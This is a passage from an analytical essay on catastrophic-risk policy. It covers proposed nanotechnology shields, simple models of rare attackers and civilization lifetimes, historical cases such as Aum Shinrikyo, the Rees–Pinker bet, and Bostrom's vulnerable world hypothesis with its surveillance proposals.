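Christine Peterson and Mark Miller, who took part in the earlier debates, worked with Allison Duettmann of the Foresight Institute to turn this distrust of central power into a technical plan. In *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks* (2017), the three wanted an active shield that no single government or company could control.

Peterson and colleagues put secure computing first, because anyone who could hack a shield running on ordinary software might take control of it. Engineers have known better methods since the 1960s and 1970s, such as capability-based security, in which a program can use only the files and devices it has been given specific permission to use. But the world has spent trillions of dollars on software that works differently. Peterson and colleagues hoped that secure systems could grow alongside the old ones and gradually replace them, as personal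 computers replaced mainframes. They admitted that none of the projects attempting this had been widely adopted. They also doubted that a disaster would help, because frightened organizations tend to spend more on the methods they already use.

The second part is monitoring. They preferred an automatic network that collects information but reveals it to a human only when it detects a danger sign agreed on beforehand. They rejected secret government surveillance because it invites abuse, and disliked letting everyone watch everyone because that would end privacy. A later version of the plan, Foresight Institute's *Defend Against Physical Threats*, compares the network to a bomb-sniffing dog, which detects explosives in a suitcase without revealing the other contents. New forms of encryption might let software examine data without decrypting it.

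ThinThread, which William Binney built as an official at the US National Security Agency, was a modest precedent. It kept data about individuals encrypted unless a judge found probable cause to connect the person with a serious crime. The idea was workable enough to build a prototype, but the agency canceled ThinThread shortly before the attacks of September 11, 2001, and eventually adopted a system without those protections.

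If the man with the drones had an unrestricted nanofactory, the shield might catch him by monitoring it. Sensors in or near his workshop would record the factory's activity in encrypted form. Software would compare that activity with the agreed danger signs and find that he was building thousands of small flying machines with injectors. Only then would the network reveal who he is and where he is, and robots would stop him. Several parties would run separate parts of the network and check one another. If one part attacked an innocent person, the others would combine against it.

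This assumes that sensors would be almost everywhere and could distinguish a weapon from a harmless product, sometimes at the scale of molecules. Foresight Institute concedes that the sensors might reach into private homes. Someone would have to define the danger signs before anyone had seen the weapon. The system's design would also be public so that people could trust it, but this would let an attacker study the danger signs and test a plan against them. Most of the watchers would have to stay honest. Other watchers could see a rogue watcher use force, but they might not notice one that quietly leaked private information.

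Peterson and colleagues cited the illegal drug trade, which is huge and has gone on for decades, as evidence of how much existing surveillance misses. They said a secret weapons laboratory could use the trade's smugglers and money launderers, and suggested that legalizing drugs might deprive such laboratories of this cover.

The plan is weakest at the moment of deployment. Engineers could probably simulate advanced nanotechnology well before they could build it, and could use that time to design the shield together, but they could also use it to design weapons. That would bring back the problem Gubrud described, in which each side has a reason to strike first. Peterson and colleagues wanted all parties to switch the shield on simultaneously and wrote, "We see no simple answer to this challenge." The later version also describes a "great fear that an active shield is itself a permanent military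 takeover."

The locked factory looks easier to start with than the shield, because a company or government with the first nanofactory could build in the lock on its own, while the shield would protect no one until rival powers cooperated. But once one unrestricted factory escapes control, only some kind of shield would still help.

### The dispute over whether it can work

This planning concerned a machine that might be impossible. Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, argued in 2001 that an assembler would need many tiny fingers to control all the atoms in a chemical reaction. The fingers would be made of atoms too, so they would not fit, and the atoms they held would stick to them. Drexler replied that enzymes and ribosomes build molecules without such fingers. Smalley answered that enzymes work in water, which severely limits what they can make.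 Drexler's examples are evidence that some molecular machines can build things, but not that hard, dry ones can build diamond.

Official reviews did not settle the matter. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization that looked into the subject in the mid-2010s, summarized two of them. Britain's Royal Society had seen no evidence for such machines in the scientific literature. The US National Academy of Sciences identified no specific error in Drexler's calculations but did not think anyone could reliably predict a future system's speed, error rate or range of products.

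Open Philanthropy also interviewed five specialists. Drexler and Phoenix thought that dangerous or transformative systems might be possible within a decade, given a lot of money and agreement on how to proceed. The other three expected such systems to take longer. About a decade later the systems don't exist, but this is little evidence of who was right, because the money and agreement never came.

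Umbrello and Baum (2018), in *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology*, asked whether the technology would be good for the world if it worked. They saw large possible benefits for the climate and for nuclear disarmament, since cheap precision weapons might let states give up nuclear ones. The danger they saw was that small groups could build and hide powerful arsenals. They tentatively expected the military effects to be good on balance, because few people seek global destruction and better surveillance could catch some of those who do. They did not estimate how many such people there are, and even a few might still be dangerous if each had a nanofactory.

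### What laboratories can do in 2026

Nobody has built a nanofactory or a fabricator for one. The closest work comes from CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa whose researchers include Freitas and Merkle. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam et al., 2025) introduced its method. An ordinary scanning tunneling microscope moves a sharp needle over a surface and measures a tiny electric current. The company inverts this arrangement. It scatters upright molecules over a surface and holds a flat silicon chip above them, so that each molecule acts as both a needle for viewing the chip and a tool for changing it.

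In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) used these tools to place carbon. Each molecule carries a pair of carbon atoms under a protective iodine atom. They remove the iodine with a voltage, turn the voltage off, touch the chip to the molecule and pull the chip away, which leaves the carbon pair on the chip. They placed nine pairs in the shape of an X. They also attached new pairs to ones already on the chip, making four-atom chains that nobody had reported before.

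Individual steps succeeded between 84 and 97 percent of the time. Building two of the four-atom chains side by side takes four steps, with success rates of 93, 97, 92 and 84 percent. The chance of completing all four without an error is therefore

0.93 × 0.97 × 0.92 × 0.84 ≈ 0.70

or about 70 percent for a structure of eight atoms, if the steps are independent.

A second team at the company worked on removing atoms. In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) found their first tool unreliable. When they pressed it against bare silicon, it left its carbon behind in 107 of 197 attempts and pulled out a silicon atom in many others. They then shortened the tool's legs and replaced one germanium atom with carbon, which made a stronger bond. The new tool removed silicon in all 163 attempts, and they used it to take out about ten atoms in sequence.

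These results count against the strongest version of Smalley's objection, since mechanical force can put chosen atoms in chosen places without a separate finger for each one. But a fabricator would have to do far more. Drexler's design required each device to perform over a million operations per second, with less than one failure in a quadrillion. Even at one atom per second, building a single billion-atom block from the 2003 scheme would take about 32 years. The carbon work takes place at 4 degrees above absolute zero, and each molecule can deliver its carbon only once, so the operators must then move to another. Chemists also make the tools by ordinary methods, whereas a machine would have to build its own tools to copy itself.

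Another route starts with soft biological materials such as DNA and protein, which Drexler and other specialists told Open Philanthropy were the more promising starting point. Researchers now routinely use AI to design proteins that do not exist in nature, but designing a protein is still far from building a factory that makes drones. Richard Jones, a physicist who also favored the soft route, doubted that it would lead to the kind of hard machines Drexler described.

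AI could speed up the other route too. Both Canadian teams used computer simulations to interpret their results, and Blue and colleagues mention machine learning as a way to recognize a tool's state. In 2017 Peterson and colleagues estimated that advanced nanotechnology was decades away. That forecast deserves less weight now that AI can do much more of the research, though somebody still has to run the experiments.

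The specialists interviewed by Open Philanthropy thought that a sudden dangerous advance was very unlikely to surprise someone watching the field closely, unless there was a large secret project. An 18-atom X is consistent with that view. The view would be less reassuring if an AI system could do ten years of this work in one year.

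## How many people would try: evidence on motive and ability

Almost all writers on the subject agree that few people would seek global destruction, but they disagree about whether the number would be small enough to be safe. Even if only one person in 100 million had this motive, that would be 80 people in a world of eight billion.

### The arithmetic of rare attackers

Suppose that *n* people are willing to attack, and that each has the same chance *p* of trying and succeeding in a given year. If they act independently, the chance that none of them succeeds is 1 − *p* multiplied by itself *n* times, so

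yearly chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With 80 willing people and a 1 percent chance for each,

1 − 0.99⁸⁰ ≈ 0.55

The yearly risk is about 55 percent, and the chance of ten years without a successful attack is about 3 in 10,000. To reduce the yearly risk to 0.1 percent, defenders would have to cut *p* from 1 percent to about 0.00125 percent, which means stopping about 99.9 percent of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. Even then, the risk over a century would be almost 10 percent.

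Both inputs are illustrative, since nobody has measured either one. Other values give very different yearly risks:

| Willing people among 8 billion | *p* = 0.1% | *p* = 1% | *p* = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (one in a billion) | 0.8% | 7.7% | 57% |
| 80 (one in 100 million) | 7.7% | 55% | over 99.9% |
| 800 (one in 10 million) | 55% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

When *p* is small, the risk depends almost entirely on *n* × *p*, the expected number of successful attacks per year. Making attackers ten times rarer therefore helps about as much as making each one ten times less likely to succeed. But the risks in the table range from near zero to near certainty, and a guess about *n* or *p* could easily be wrong by a factor of 100. So the formula is more useful for working out how good a safeguard must be than for predicting a catastrophe. Yudkowsky's deck of cards was an informal version of the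 same calculation.

The formula also assumes that one person's attempt doesn't affect the chance of another's, but real killers copy one another. Amodei notes that serial killers were common in the 1970s and 1980s and mass shooters became more common in the 1990s and 2000s, though no new technology explains the change. If people with more powerful weapons followed trends too, their attacks would cluster, with more years without attacks than the formula implies and several attacks in some other years.

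The same laws of physics also apply to every attacker, so if the weapon is impossible, all of them will fail. Suppose there is an even chance that it is impossible, so that *p* is zero for everyone, and an even chance that it works and *p* is 2 percent. The average is still 1 percent, but the risk in the first year falls from 55 to about 40 percent, and the chance of getting through ten years rises from almost nothing to about 50 percent. Putting a single best guess for *p* into the formula and running it for decades therefore overstates the danger.

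### How long a civilization would last

The physician John Sotos used the same mathematics to estimate the lifetime of a whole civilization. Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, counted everyone who controls a means of ending civilization, whether or not they want to use it. He called this number *E*, and gave each of them the same yearly probability *P* of using it for any reason, including by accident. The chance that civilization survives for *y* years is then

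*C*(*y*) = (1 − *P*)^(*E* × *y*)

and the time by which half of all such civilizations would be gone is

median survival ≈ 0.7 ÷ (*E* × *P*) years

In the earlier example, eight billion people are capable and each has a one in 10 billion chance of succeeding per year. Under this model, *E* × *P* is then 0.8 and the median survival is less than 11 months.

Sotos put *E* at about 2 today, counting the leaders of the United States and Russia. To see how far biotechnology might raise it, he searched PubMed, an index of medical research, and found that more than 1.5 million people had written articles on genetic techniques over eight years. About 180,000 had written at least five. He thought a few innovations could quickly raise *E* to 10,000. If *P* were one in 10 million, the median survival would then be about 700 years, with a 1 percent chance of collapse in the first ten.

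He also imagined hospitals employing a million people to engineer viruses as treatments. To keep the risk of collapse to 1 percent over ten years, *P* would have to stay below one in a billion, which he thought might be impossible "given human nature." If *E* rises by 1 percent a year, median survival falls from 600 years to about 190.

These are calculations from assumed values. The people on Sotos's list cannot end civilization today, and he chose *P* without measuring it. He also kept both numbers constant, so the model cannot represent a society that builds defenses after a near miss. He answered that defenders would have to detect an attack, identify the germ, and then develop, test, make and distribute a remedy before the disease took hold, while attackers could switch to another germ. That answer is good for the next few decades but much less convincing over the 56,000 years he modeled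 to explain why astronomers see no other civilizations.

Sotos believed his figures were a best case, because letting *P* vary around its average would shorten survival. He was right for the case where *P* differs between people, since a few very dangerous individuals can matter more than a million harmless ones. But uncertainty about a value of *P* that everyone shares has the opposite effect, as in the example of the weapon that might not work.

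His extreme case is a person who learns a technique in order to end the world. For that person *P* is 1, and the good behavior of all the other experts makes no difference.

### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is the best evidence of what happens when a well-funded private group wants to cause mass death. *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, an article from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, describes the cult's biological weapons program as the most extensive that any non-state group has run. That program failed, but in March 1995 the cult released sarin, a nerve gas, in the Tokyo subway. Reported deaths range from 12 to 14, partly because some victims died later, and thousands of people needed treatment.

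The cult combined Buddhist, Hindu and Christian ideas. According to *Agential Risks* (Torres, 2016), the cult expected Armageddon to come as a third world war, which only its members and people with "great karma" would survive. Torres interprets the subway attack as an attempt to start this war.

Aum had thousands of followers, plenty of money, its own laboratories and several trained scientists. Seiichi Endo, its lead biological expert, had studied virology at Kyoto University. He tried to produce anthrax and Ebola but failed, which Amodei attributes to a lack of expertise and resources.

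In *Aum Shinrikyo*, Danzig, Sageman and Leighton (2011) investigated the cult's biological and chemical weapons program through interviews with former insiders, some of them on death row. At the study's launch, Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, said that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", whereas a trained chemist can follow a recipe (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011).

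This supports the view that skill is a strong barrier, at least in biology. But the cult kept going despite frequent mistakes, and Fox News' *Study* reported that Danzig and his colleagues considered this persistence the key to its success with sarin. A group that survives its failures learns from them, so *p* goes up with each attempt. Aum had time to learn because nobody stopped it. It had already killed people with sarin in Matsumoto in 1994, and the police did not raid its main compound until after the subway attack.

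*A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) reports that after the attack, several senior American figures predicted a mass-casualty attack with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons within five or ten years. About 25 years later, no such attack had happened. That is evidence against the highest estimates, but the chance of 25 years without an attack would be about 60 percent if the risk were a steady 2 percent a year, and about 7 percent even if it were 10 percent a year. Also, very few people had the necessary skill during those years.

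### Killing many people and killing everyone

Aum expected its members to survive, so it did not want human extinction. To separate such groups from people who do want extinction, Torres asks who would press a "doomsday button" if every citizen could reach one. Someone who wanted to end the species would have to want both his own death and everyone else's, and Torres found no notable sect that did. Thirty-nine members of the Heaven's Gate cult killed themselves in 1997, expecting to board an alien spacecraft, but they did not attack anyone else.

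Most terrorists fail the test easily because their goals need a surviving population. The Irish Republican Army could not have united Ireland by destroying the world, as Torres (2016), in *Who would destroy the world?*, pointed out. Leaving aside states and superintelligent machines, Torres thought four kinds of people might press the button:

- individuals with a private grudge, such as some school shooters
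- radical environmentalists who want to save other species from humans
- religious believers who think that the world must be destroyed to be saved
- negative utilitarians, who hold that the only moral aim is to reduce suffering and might conclude that a world without people is best

The last group is mostly hypothetical. The philosopher R. N. Smart described a benevolent "world-exploder" in 1958 as an objection to negative utilitarianism. Most people who find the theory attractive look for a version that doesn't imply the world should be destroyed.

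The case for the first group is stronger. Eric Harris and Dylan Klebold murdered 13 people at Columbine High School in 1999. They had also placed propane bombs in a cafeteria with 488 students in it, but the bombs failed to explode. Harris had written in his journal about wanting to kill all of humanity. Torres thinks both would plausibly have pressed the button. Nobody can know whether they would have, but Harris's actions, at least, were consistent with his stated wish.

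Torres's environmental example is less convincing. In 2010 James Lee took hostages at the Discovery Channel's headquarters and demanded that people stop having children. Torres says Lee would probably have pressed a button that sterilized everyone. But Lee also demanded new television programs to teach people how to improve the natural world, which suggests he still hoped to persuade them.

More people might devastate civilization than want human extinction. Kaczynski wanted to destroy industrial society, not kill everyone, but billions of people depend on industry for food. A cult might expect to survive its own plague, and a killer might only want to kill more people than the previous killer did. Bostrom's "apocalyptic residual", the few people who would destroy civilization even if doing so harmed them badly, also covers many of these cases.

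People's goals also affect which weapon they would choose. A negative utilitarian would not want a disease that kills half of humanity and leaves the rest to grieve, while someone like Kaczynski might prefer it to a machine that consumes the biosphere. Any one weapon would therefore appeal to only some of the people willing to do terrible harm. A nanofactory that could make all of these weapons would let each of them choose the one that suited their goals.

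Researchers have collected cases of people who wished for humanity's death, but apparently nobody has worked out how common such people are. No one has counted how many mass killers wanted as many deaths as possible and how many wanted particular people dead.

### What the number of killers suggests

The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks the pool of possible attackers is small. He argued that if many people wanted senseless destruction, every city would have daily bombings, mass shootings and sabotage, which is not the case. The blog vvattsupwiththat (2021) reproduces his argument from the terms of a bet.

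The absence of daily attacks in every city is evidence against the view that a large share of humanity is murderous. It does little to distinguish between 8 and 8,000 people willing to attack, since either number is far too small to produce attacks that often and in that many places.

Public shootings give a rough idea of how many people would try to commit mass murder. In the United States, between five and ten people a year carry out a public shooting that kills at least four others, or about one in every 34 to 70 million people. The same rate worldwide would mean roughly 120 to 240 such killers a year, though the true figure is probably lower because most countries have lower rates. Most of these killers choose a particular school, workplace or group of people. If one in 100 would have preferred to kill everyone, the US rate applied worldwide would produce one or two such attackers a year.

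Airline pilots are a useful comparison because they already have the means to kill a hundred or more people, and almost none do. Perhaps 300,000 people fly airliners. Since 2010 investigators have attributed two crashes to pilots who deliberately killed everyone on board, one in Namibia in 2013 and the Germanwings crash in the French Alps in 2015. People suspect the same of a few other crashes. Two cases in about five million pilot-years is one in 2.5 million per year. That is four times the value of *P* that gave Sotos's civilization a median lifespan of 700 years, and 400 times the limit he calculated for a million hospital workers.

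This rate could underestimate or overestimate the risk of misuse. Airlines screen pilots and usually put two in the cockpit, so an unscreened population might do worse. But the pilots apparently wanted to die, and there is no sign that they would have gone out of their way to kill a million people. The rate does show that some risk remains even in a trusted, carefully selected profession.

### Whether ability and motive coincide

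In his January 2026 essay, Amodei suggests why skilled people have caused so few disasters. Someone who could release a plague today probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a disciplined personality, a promising career and a lot to lose. People like that seldom want to murder strangers, and the "disturbed loner" who wants to do so usually lacks the skill. Amodei thinks ability and motive may even be negatively correlated.

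He fears that AI will break this link by giving loners the skills of experts. He suspects that many people might want to kill on a huge scale, and that if doing so becomes easy, "sooner or later one of them will do it."

The argument does not need skill and motive to be negatively correlated, because giving everyone the skill would matter far more than the character of the people who have it now. Sotos counted 180,000 people who had signed at least five articles on genetic techniques. If one in 100 million of them were willing to start a plague, the expected number of people with both skill and motive would be about 0.002. If all eight billion people had the same skill, the number would be 80, about 44,000 times as many. If experts are ten times less likely than other people to want mass murder, the increase is about 440,000 times. If they are ten times more likely to want it, the increase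 is still about 4,400 times.

Educated terrorists are an obvious objection to Amodei's view that capable people are, on average, less murderous. Mohamed Atta, who led the September 11 hijackers, had studied architecture and city planning in Cairo and Hamburg, and Aum attracted scientists. Amodei replies in a footnote that this is to be expected if successful attacks are difficult, because only capable people can carry them out. He predicts that many less able people would also carry out attacks if they became easy, as has happened with crimes that take little skill, such as school shootings.

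That explains why successful attackers are educated, but not why educated people join violent movements. According to research Torres cites, the largest group among members of the Earth Liberation Front, a radical environmental movement, was well-educated men who were good with technology. They did not have to succeed at anything difficult to join. So the negative correlation is probably weaker among people with an ideology than among disturbed loners. But few of these movements want unlimited death, and the Earth Liberation Front mostly destroyed property.

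### Attackers who did less than they could

Some people who had the means to do more harm held back. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a biodefense researcher for the US Army, mailed the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. Ivins died before he could stand trial. Some of the letters told their readers to take penicillin, which suggests that the sender was not trying to kill as many people as possible. Amodei says that attackers like Ivins, Kaczynski and Aum did not use contagious germs because they lacked the ability to make or obtain them. That explanation fits Aum, but Ivins was a career microbiologist, and a limited motive seems to explain his case at least as well.

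In 1984 the Rajneeshees, a religious group in Oregon, contaminated restaurant food, hoping to keep local people from voting. They made 751 people ill but killed no one, and their goal did not require any deaths. In 2004 Marvin Heemeyer, a Colorado welder with a grudge against his town, armored a bulldozer and knocked down buildings for more than two hours. He was the only person who died, and some residents said he had gone out of his way not to hurt anyone.

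These cases make the number of dangerous people look smaller, because a grievance is usually limited to a particular target. They offer little reassurance about someone like Harris. An attacker with a limited aim holds back because more deaths would not help him, a reason that doesn't apply to someone who wants everyone dead.

Amodei thinks the best objection to his own argument is that a disturbed person may not want to use biology. A germ could infect the attacker, is hard to aim, and does not suit the military fantasies that many violent people have. The work might also take months even with an AI's help, and most such people may not be that patient. Amodei considers this "very flimsy protection", since motives can change and committed terrorists will put in the time. He still says he would bet against attacks happening as soon as they become possible.

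He is probably right about patience, because even some loners have plenty of it. Harris and Klebold built 99 improvised explosive devices, and Heemeyer worked on his bulldozer for more than a year. The objection is stronger if most people who would kill on impulse give up during a long project, which could greatly reduce *n*. It would not apply if a nanofactory could deliver a finished weapon within hours.

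### The Rees and Pinker bet

In 2002 the astronomer Martin Rees bet $1,000 that an instance of "bioerror or bioterror" would have killed a million people by 2020, according to a passage from his book *Our Final Hour* quoted in Hennessy's View's *Sir Martin Rees and His Thousand-Dollar Bet*. Pinker took the other side in 2017, for $400. By then the terms required a million casualties from a single event, within a six-month period starting no later than the end of 2020. Casualties included people who needed hospital treatment as well as the dead.

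Rees expected that thousands or even millions of people would be able to cause a biological disaster by 2020. He worried about both organized terrorists and "individual weirdos" with the mindset of people who write computer viruses. He thought regulations would work about as well as the drug laws. Pinker answered that an extreme event that has never happened is unlikely to happen soon, and pointed to the small death toll of past bioterrorism. The historical record supports Pinker's view, but it mostly covers people who lacked the ability to cause such a disaster, and Rees forecast that many more would soon have it.

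Then COVID-19 caused well over a million deaths within the period. Rees and Pinker agreed that Rees would win if the virus had come from a laboratory, but the evidence was disputed, and the bet was still open when Rees wrote about it in *Wagering on catastrophe* in June 2021. In 2022 they agreed that Rees would win if two public health agencies from a list of 11 had said by the end of 2024 that a laboratory origin was more likely than not (Ridley, *Wuhan wager*).

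They took the rule from a forecasting website, and Metaculus' *Health agencies claim COVID lab origin* (2020) resolved as "No" in January 2025, so Pinker won on the agreed terms. Pinker had already acknowledged in *The inside story of my Covid bio bet* (2024) that winning would not settle the scientific question. He told Ridley that he put the chance of a laboratory leak at 0.6, so he thought he probably deserved to lose the bet, even though he expected to win it.

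The bet would have counted a laboratory leak, but a leak is an accident and would not be evidence of how many people want to kill. Rees's forecast was far off on bioterror alone, since no one is known to have killed even a hundred people in a deliberate biological attack during the years the bet covered.

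## Since 2018: the vulnerable world hypothesis and the price of surveillance

Rees and Pinker argued over how soon someone would kill a million people with a germ. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, which people were already discussing in 2018, Bostrom asked what a society could do about a weapon so easy to use that a few people willing to use it would be too many. Part of his answer was to watch everyone all the time, and much of the later debate has been about this surveillance.

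### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from a giant urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and the rest have been various shades of gray. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which he attributes to luck rather than careful policy. People cannot un-invent a technology, so nobody could put a black ball back.

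The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. More exactly, if technological development continues, people will eventually acquire capabilities that are extremely likely to devastate civilization, unless the world has moved far enough out of the "semi-anarchic default condition".

That condition combines limited policing, unreliable cooperation between states, and a range of motives wide enough to include those of the apocalyptic residual. Even well-run countries are in it to some degree, since murders still happen there.

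A society that changed these conditions enough could survive even if the urn contains a black ball, so the hypothesis does not imply that civilization is doomed. Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

### Easy nukes

Bostrom's main thought experiment starts with the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in September 1933 after reading that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from atoms as "moonshine". An atomic bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, some glass and a metal object had been enough.

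Szilard would first try to keep the discovery secret. He could ask other physicists not to publish related work, but few would agree without knowing why, and telling them would spread the secret. In a real case, Ted Taylor, a leading American bomb designer, told a journalist that there was a very simple way to make a bomb but refused to describe it. According to Nielsen, his published remarks led at least two people to work out plausible designs, though neither had the plutonium.

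Suppose Szilard then persuades the US government to ban nuclear physics outside secure laboratories. University departments close, and the physicists who lose their jobs wonder what the danger could be. Some work it out and tell their friends. Scientists in other countries make the same discovery independently.

The government could go after the materials instead. Society could not do without metal, but the government could ban glass and seize batteries. Old glass would still lie all over the country, and some people would have hidden their batteries. Nihilists, extortionists and people who were merely curious would destroy many cities. The survivors would live without electricity, under constant police raids, and the authorities might execute anyone they caught with the wrong materials. Bostrom calls this the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one, factions fight civil wars with nuclear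 weapons until nobody can build a bomb, and the danger returns as soon as people learn to make glass and electricity again.

Since a battery and some glass do not make a bomb, the story is only useful if something like it could still happen. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, gives some reasons to think it could. One is that a nuclear explosion contains surprisingly little energy for its effect. At a wholesale price of 5 cents per kilowatt hour, the electricity equal to a one-kiloton explosion would cost

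(4.2 × 10¹² joules ÷ 3.6 × 10⁶ joules per kilowatt hour) × $0.05 ≈ $58,000

A large American thermonuclear bomb costs even less per kiloton, about $8,000. So the material, not the energy, keeps nuclear weapons out of private hands. Nobody could have known that before physicists studied the reaction.

Nielsen argues that a simple recipe for catastrophe could exist even if it has never arisen in nature, because natural processes produce combinations more or less at random and there are far too many to get through in a few billion years. Someone who understands the physics can go straight to the dangerous ones.

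He also imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide, which puts out ordinary fires, and sand made of magnesium grains with a thin protective coating. Its inhabitants might never have seen a fire. But if one of them made a little oxygen and a hot enough spark, the magnesium could catch fire and keep burning by taking oxygen from the carbon dioxide, until the fire spread across the planet. The example shows how a world could look safe to intelligent people who had not yet learned the relevant science. It is not evidence that Earth has a similar weakness, and Nielsen did only basic checks of the chemistry.

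He calls such things "recipes for ruin", meaning simple, easily followed and immensely destructive recipes that are almost impossible to govern.

### How easy is too easy

Bostrom calls the problem in the nuclear story a Type-1 vulnerability. It exists when a technology is so destructive and easy to use that, in the semi-anarchic condition, the apocalyptic residual will almost certainly use it to devastate civilization.

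The more damage each attack does, the less easy it has to be. With his threshold of about 1.2 billion deaths,

attacks needed = 1.2 billion ÷ deaths per attack

A germ that kills 1.2 billion people can be quite difficult to make and still be a Type-1 vulnerability, because one successful attack is enough. A bomb that kills a million people would have to be very easy to make, because it would take 1,200 successful attacks to kill as many. The attackers would not have to cooperate or even know of each other.

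Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to a group that no punishment would deter. One in a million would be 8,000 people, a hundred times the 80 in the earlier calculation. He offers no count to support this estimate, and the evidence on actual killers is too thin to confirm it or rule it out.

His other types do not depend on unusual motives:

- **Type-2a ("safe first strike"):** powerful actors, usually states, can devastate civilization and have strong incentives to do it.
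- **Type-2b ("worse global warming"):** a great many people have an incentive to do something slightly harmful, and together they devastate civilization.
- **Type-0 ("surprising strangelets"):** a technology has a hidden danger, so that people devastate civilization by accident, for example with a physics experiment that turns the Earth into a strange form of matter.

### Restricting technology

Bostrom considers four ways to make a vulnerable world stable: restricting technology, changing people's motives, much better policing and much stronger global governance. He thinks the first two can help, but not enough.

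Bostrom thinks that stopping nearly all invention everywhere is hardly realistic, and that permanent stagnation would itself be a catastrophe. Narrower restrictions make more sense to him. For example, he would discourage research on enriching uranium with lasers, because slightly cheaper nuclear power is not worth making bombs easier to build. He also wants to slow down dangerous technologies in general and speed up protective ones, such as systems that detect disease outbreaks. This would delay the danger, but it does not solve the problem if the weapon stays much easier to build than the defense.

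Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, think Bostrom gives up on bans too easily. They ask why carefully slowing some technologies and speeding up others worldwide should be more feasible than banning the dangerous ones. Their example of a successful ban is the 1976 treaty against changing the environment for military purposes. The United States had tried to lengthen the monsoon during the Vietnam War to disrupt enemy supplies, and the treaty seems to have curtailed further research. The precedent is encouraging but fairly weak, because few states had such programs and making it rain was not a decisive weapon. A ban on something that every army or company wanted would be much harder to maintain.

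Any ban also requires people to recognize the black ball before they draw it. Ćirković (2024), in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, objects that the urn makes invention look more random than it is. New technologies grow out of existing ones, so he wants researchers to map possible technologies, like the "tech trees" in strategy games, and mark the dangerous branches. He compares this to the work of a good car mechanic, who can find out what is likely to fail without knowing every detail of every part.

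But a mechanic works on a machine that people designed and understand. In 1933 nobody could have confidently marked the uranium bomb on such a map, because scientists didn't discover uranium fission until 1938. A map could help with dangers one or two steps away, such as mirror bacteria. It would also show attackers where to look, as Taylor's remark did, so the most useful parts might have to stay secret.

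### Changing motives

A weapon that lets one person kill billions would be a threat even if only one person in the world were willing to use it. Making people kinder would therefore help only if it worked on everyone. For weapons that require many attackers, Bostrom estimates that halving the "apocalyptic residual", the people willing to cause such destruction, would reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 percent.

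His reasoning is that nobody knows how many attackers a new weapon would require, even to the nearest power of ten. Suppose 10,000 people are willing to attack, and the number required is equally likely to be between 1 and 10, between 10 and 100, and so on up to 10,000. If half the attackers change their minds, this saves civilization only if the weapon requires between 5,000 and 10,000 of them. The chance of that is

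log₁₀(2) ÷ log₁₀(10,000) = 0.30 ÷ 4 ≈ 7.5 percent

This assumes that all the willing people attack and succeed. If there are only a few of them and each has a small chance of success, the earlier formula applies, and halving their number almost halves the yearly risk. Reducing the number of dangerous people could therefore lower the risk much more than Bostrom suggests while the weapon is difficult to use, but very little once it is easy to use.

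He similarly argues that a new weapon might at first require expert skill and a particular kind of laboratory, in which case screening the people who work there could help for several years. But secrecy fails when other people rediscover the idea, controls on materials fail when the ingredients are widely available, and punishment does not deter someone who expects to die.

### The high-tech panopticon

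That leaves what Bostrom calls preventive policing, the ability to stop almost anyone who starts preparing an act of mass destruction. To show what this might require, he describes a "high-tech panopticon", named after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison where a guard could watch any inmate at any time.

Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The name is deliberately Orwellian. The tag sends encrypted sound and video to computers, where AI software classifies what the wearer's hands are doing and what objects are nearby. If something looks suspicious, a "freedom officer" at a monitoring station watches the recording. The officer can ask the wearer for an explanation or a better view, or send a drone or the police. People may take the tag off only in places that have enough sensors of their own, as most buildings do. People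 would not be able to hide anything from the system by encrypting it, because the cameras could see what they type.

Bostrom calculates that if this surveillance system cost about $140 per person each year, covering the whole world would take less than 1 percent of global output. For eight billion people, that is $1.1 trillion a year. The $140 is the price at which the system would become affordable, not an engineering estimate. He thinks the system might save money at that price because it would prevent so much ordinary crime.

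The officers' attention may be a bigger problem than the money. If the software wrongly flagged each person only once a year, which would be very accurate for constant surveillance, it would raise 22 million false alarms a day. If each alarm took ten minutes to check, about 460,000 officers would have to work eight hours every day. The world could afford that many officers, but they would almost never see a real plotter. If there were 80 plotters and each triggered one alarm a year, there would be 100 million false alarms for every real one. An officer who checked 48 alarms a day would 
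come across a plotter about once every 5,700 years, and might easily dismiss that alarm as false too.

If the software sent officers only its most alarming cases, a careful plotter would be more likely to escape notice. It would also have to recognize an entirely new weapon. Bostrom accepts that success would depend on how long an attack takes to prepare, how visible the preparations are and whether they look different from harmless work. Enriching uranium for a year would be fairly conspicuous, but growing a germ might look just like making a vaccine.

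Bostrom thinks that after attackers had destroyed a few cities, the public might support locking up a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. With 80 plotters in a world of 8 billion people, that would mean 8,000 innocent prisoners, so the authorities would need a test that wrongly flagged only one person in a million. Nobody has such a test for future mass murderers. A milder version of the surveillance scheme would require only listed suspects to wear tags, but it would miss anyone who had given no cause for suspicion.

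### Safeguards and timing

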